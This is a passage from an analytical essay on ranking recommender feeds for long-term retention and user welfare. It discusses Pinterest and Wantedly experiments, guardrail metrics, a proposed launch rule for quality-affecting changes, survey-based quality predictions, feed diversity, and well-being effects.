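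A later Pinterest project, described in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), looked for early behaviour that precedes lasting use. The researchers studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days a week for the next two weeks. Saving pins and exploring related ones were still positively associated with later use after the researchers allowed for how many pins people had seen and how they usually behaved. Frequent clicking was positively associated with later use before this adjustment but negatively associated after it.

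Pinterest therefore gives a pin credit for what happens later in the session:

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the next action, such as a save or a download, and γ discounts later actions. With γ at 0.8, a save worth 1 adds 1 if it comes next and 0.64 if it comes two steps later. Another term penalises pins that people open and leave almost immediately. The engineers choose weights that improve retention while keeping immediate engagement roughly constant.

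The first version of the penalty counted any visit to a pin that lasted under a second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but when Pinterest measured for longer, it found that less active users were engaging and returning less. These users often need less time to decide whether a pin is worth a further tap, so Pinterest cut their threshold to half a second. In a month-long test of the new version, the trends in active users were positive for both groups.

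### Ranking job seekers for retention

On a job-matching site, another match matters most to someone who has few. A first match might raise a person's chance of staying on the site from 50% to 65%, and a tenth from 90% to 90.5%, but a system that maximises matches counts both equally. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) proposes ranking people by how much a match would increase retention across both sides in total, but does not test the method on a live platform.

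Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, tried a simpler version on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese site where recruiters contact candidates. They raised the scores of candidates who had recently heard from fewer than three recruiters, provided that a match was reasonably likely:

new score = old score + βγⁿ

Here n is the number of times the candidate has appeared near the top of recruiters' lists. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the boost is 0.1 for someone who hasn't appeared there and 0.035 after ten appearances.

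The test ran from 10 November to 8 December 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters and more than 20,000 candidates in each group. The odds that a candidate left were 4.3% lower with the boost (p = 0.128), but the data are compatible with anything from a 10% reduction to a 1% increase. Some candidates appeared to recruiters in both groups, which makes the groups harder to compare. The boost could harm recruiters if it fills their lists with weaker candidates, and candidates could game it by ignoring messages or opening new accounts.

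### Which tests measured the long run?

| Added to the ranking score | Length of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted intention to return (Bakhshi and colleagues) | 14 days | Sessions per user +0.030%, reported content −1.36% |
| Predicted match with interests (Meta) | Not given | Engagement +5.2%, low survey ratings −6.84% |
| Saves followed by revisits (Jiang and colleagues) | 59 days | Active users +0.10%, time spent +0.39% |
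| Credit for later actions (Wang and colleagues) | 3–4 weeks | Weekly active users +0.1% |
| Penalty for abandoned pins, revised (Wang and colleagues) | About a month | Successful sessions +0.16%, time spent +0.35% |
| Boost for candidates at risk of leaving (Ute and colleagues) | 4 weeks | Odds of leaving −4.3%, not significant |

Engagement and survey ratings are also proxies. The tests at Pinterest and Wantedly counted returning users, but only for one or two months. If an effect on active users starts at zero and approaches its eventual size with the half-life of about a month that Sigerson and colleagues report, it averages about 45% of that size over a 59-day test and about 15% over 14 days. The gains at Pinterest may therefore keep growing, but a test of that length could also miss a later decline. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results don't establish longer-run value to users.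 Quality scores are the only substitute with public evidence from as long as two years, and that evidence doesn't include precise figures.

### Limits on harm

A platform can leave some of its goals out of the ranking score and protect them with guardrail metrics, refusing to launch changes that make those metrics worse. A strict guardrail sets a margin, such as a 1% rise in exposure to clickbait, and blocks a change unless the whole confidence interval for its effect is on the safe side of that margin.

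A weaker version requires only that a test find no significant harm, which a small test can easily satisfy. Ute and colleagues found no evidence that their boost drove companies away. They estimated that the share of companies leaving rose by 0.6 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.77. The implied confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of almost 5, so the test could have missed a serious loss of customers.

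Guardrails also need to cover different groups of users separately. Pinterest's first penalty harmed less active users even though the total across all users improved. Guardrails also protect only what the company chooses. Meta's "revenue guardrails", for example, limited the team that was supposed to remove fraudulent advertisers.

Small harms can also add up. Five launches that each raise exposure to clickbait by 0.9% would each stay within a 1% limit per launch, but together they would raise it by 4.6%. A platform could measure the total by withholding all five from a holdout group of users, but holdouts take too much engineering work for most platforms to run one for every change.

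### A launch rule for changes to quality

Reversals seem to be rare overall but more common when a change affects content quality, so a platform should give a two-week result less weight for such changes. Suppose a change produces a 0.4% gain at first, which would become a 0.6% loss in the long run if the effect reversed. The expected long-run effect is a 0.39% gain if the chance of a reversal is 1%, but a 0.1% loss if the chance is 50%. The platform should launch the change only if it thinks the chance is below 40%.

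A rule based on this reasoning might look as follows, with margins that each platform would have to set for itself.

| Engagement after two weeks | Quality after two weeks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Within the margin | Launch |
| Up | Worse than the margin allows | Redesign, or run a long test |
| Slightly down | Clearly better | Run a long test |
| Down | No better | Drop |

The third row would keep a platform from giving up after a few bad weeks on changes like YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos. The rule sorts changes by their measured effect on quality rather than by the team's stated aim, because a team in a hurry would call every change routine.

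Suppose a change raises engagement by 0.4% and exposure to clickbait by 5%. If people see 100 posts a day and four are clickbait, that number rises to 4.2. If they click on 15% of clickbait and 5% of everything else, they made 5.4 clicks a day before the change. Replacing 0.2 ordinary posts with clickbait adds 0.02 clicks, or 0.37%, so the extra clickbait could account for almost the entire gain.

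With a 1% margin, the change falls in the second row. The easiest next step is to strengthen the clickbait penalty until exposure to clickbait returns to its old level, then repeat the two-week test. If the gain disappears, it came from the clickbait and the team can drop the change. If a 0.3% gain remains, the team can launch the revised change like any other.

If the team still wants the original version, it needs a long test. With a half-life of 30 days, seven-eighths of the effect on active users would appear by the end of three months, so the team should judge the change by the final weeks. The test also needs about nine million people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 0.2% loss when there is none, assuming active days vary between users as much, relative to their average, as the posts in the earlier A/B example. Few companies can test on that many users, and those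 that can't should leave the change out. Even after a successful test, the team should keep a small holdout, since the decline in Facebook's experiment was reported after two years.

### Are survey models too weak?

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means they explained only about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still be useful because the platform uses them to make many choices. If it picks the top tenth of posts by predicted rating, and the predicted and real ratings are both normally distributed, the real ratings of those posts will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. Engagement predictions are also imperfect guides to what people value, and combining the two kinds of prediction can reduce the errors of each.

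Better models are probably possible. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), people guessed how they would rate films they hadn't yet seen. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings they made at least 30 days later, compared with 0.55 and 0.44 for two recommender systems. But the guesses were no better than the stronger system at ranking each person's films. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't, and weighting can correct only for differences that the platform has measured.

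### Would feeds become narrower?

In an experiment by Milli and colleagues, most of the posts removed by ranking on stated preference came from users' political opponents. A platform could counter this by rewarding variety. Wang and colleagues doubled the training weight of pins that people engaged with outside their established interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of content rose by 0.18%, and saves rose too.

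More variety can sometimes reduce engagement, however. Jiang and colleagues mention earlier Pinterest experiments in which deliberately diversifying recommendations cut clicks and saves by more than 1%. It is also easier to enjoy discovering a new hobby, such as sewing, than the other party's views on immigration. Bridging addresses political narrowing more directly, but it favours posts that both sides already like, so it may hide sincere disagreement as well as insults.

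### Who decides what counts as quality?

YouTube says it will overrule viewers who are very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat. Many people would agree with that, but the same system lets a company demote a view that is merely unpopular. Surveys don't remove the problem, because staff choose the questions. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation.

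Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, replied to Hendrix that a platform can't avoid choosing, since ranking political posts by engagement also favours some of them over others. He is right, but this doesn't show that the platform should make that choice. The objection is weakest for scores whose standards most people share, such as scores for spam or misleading headlines, and strongest for scores that judge political claims. Publishing the raters' guidelines, as YouTube does, at least lets outsiders dispute them.

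### Does better retention mean better lives?

A platform could follow all of this advice and still not make its users better off. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in well-being between users who got the change and those held out of it for six months. If the two groups were of equal size, the survey would probably have detected a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Effects can be larger than average in particular groups, such as people with eating disorders who see many diet videos, and these experiments can't measure effects on society as a whole.

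Practitioners have had more success with narrow aims. One platform reported that it could reduce how often strangers made unwanted contact with teenagers, but that raising general well-being was much harder. Instagram found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on well-being. Meta has regularly asked users whether they had experienced bullying, misinformation or other problems in the past week. A launch rule could set limits on the rates of these reported problems, as it does on clickbait, so that it would account for some of the harm to people who keep using the platform.
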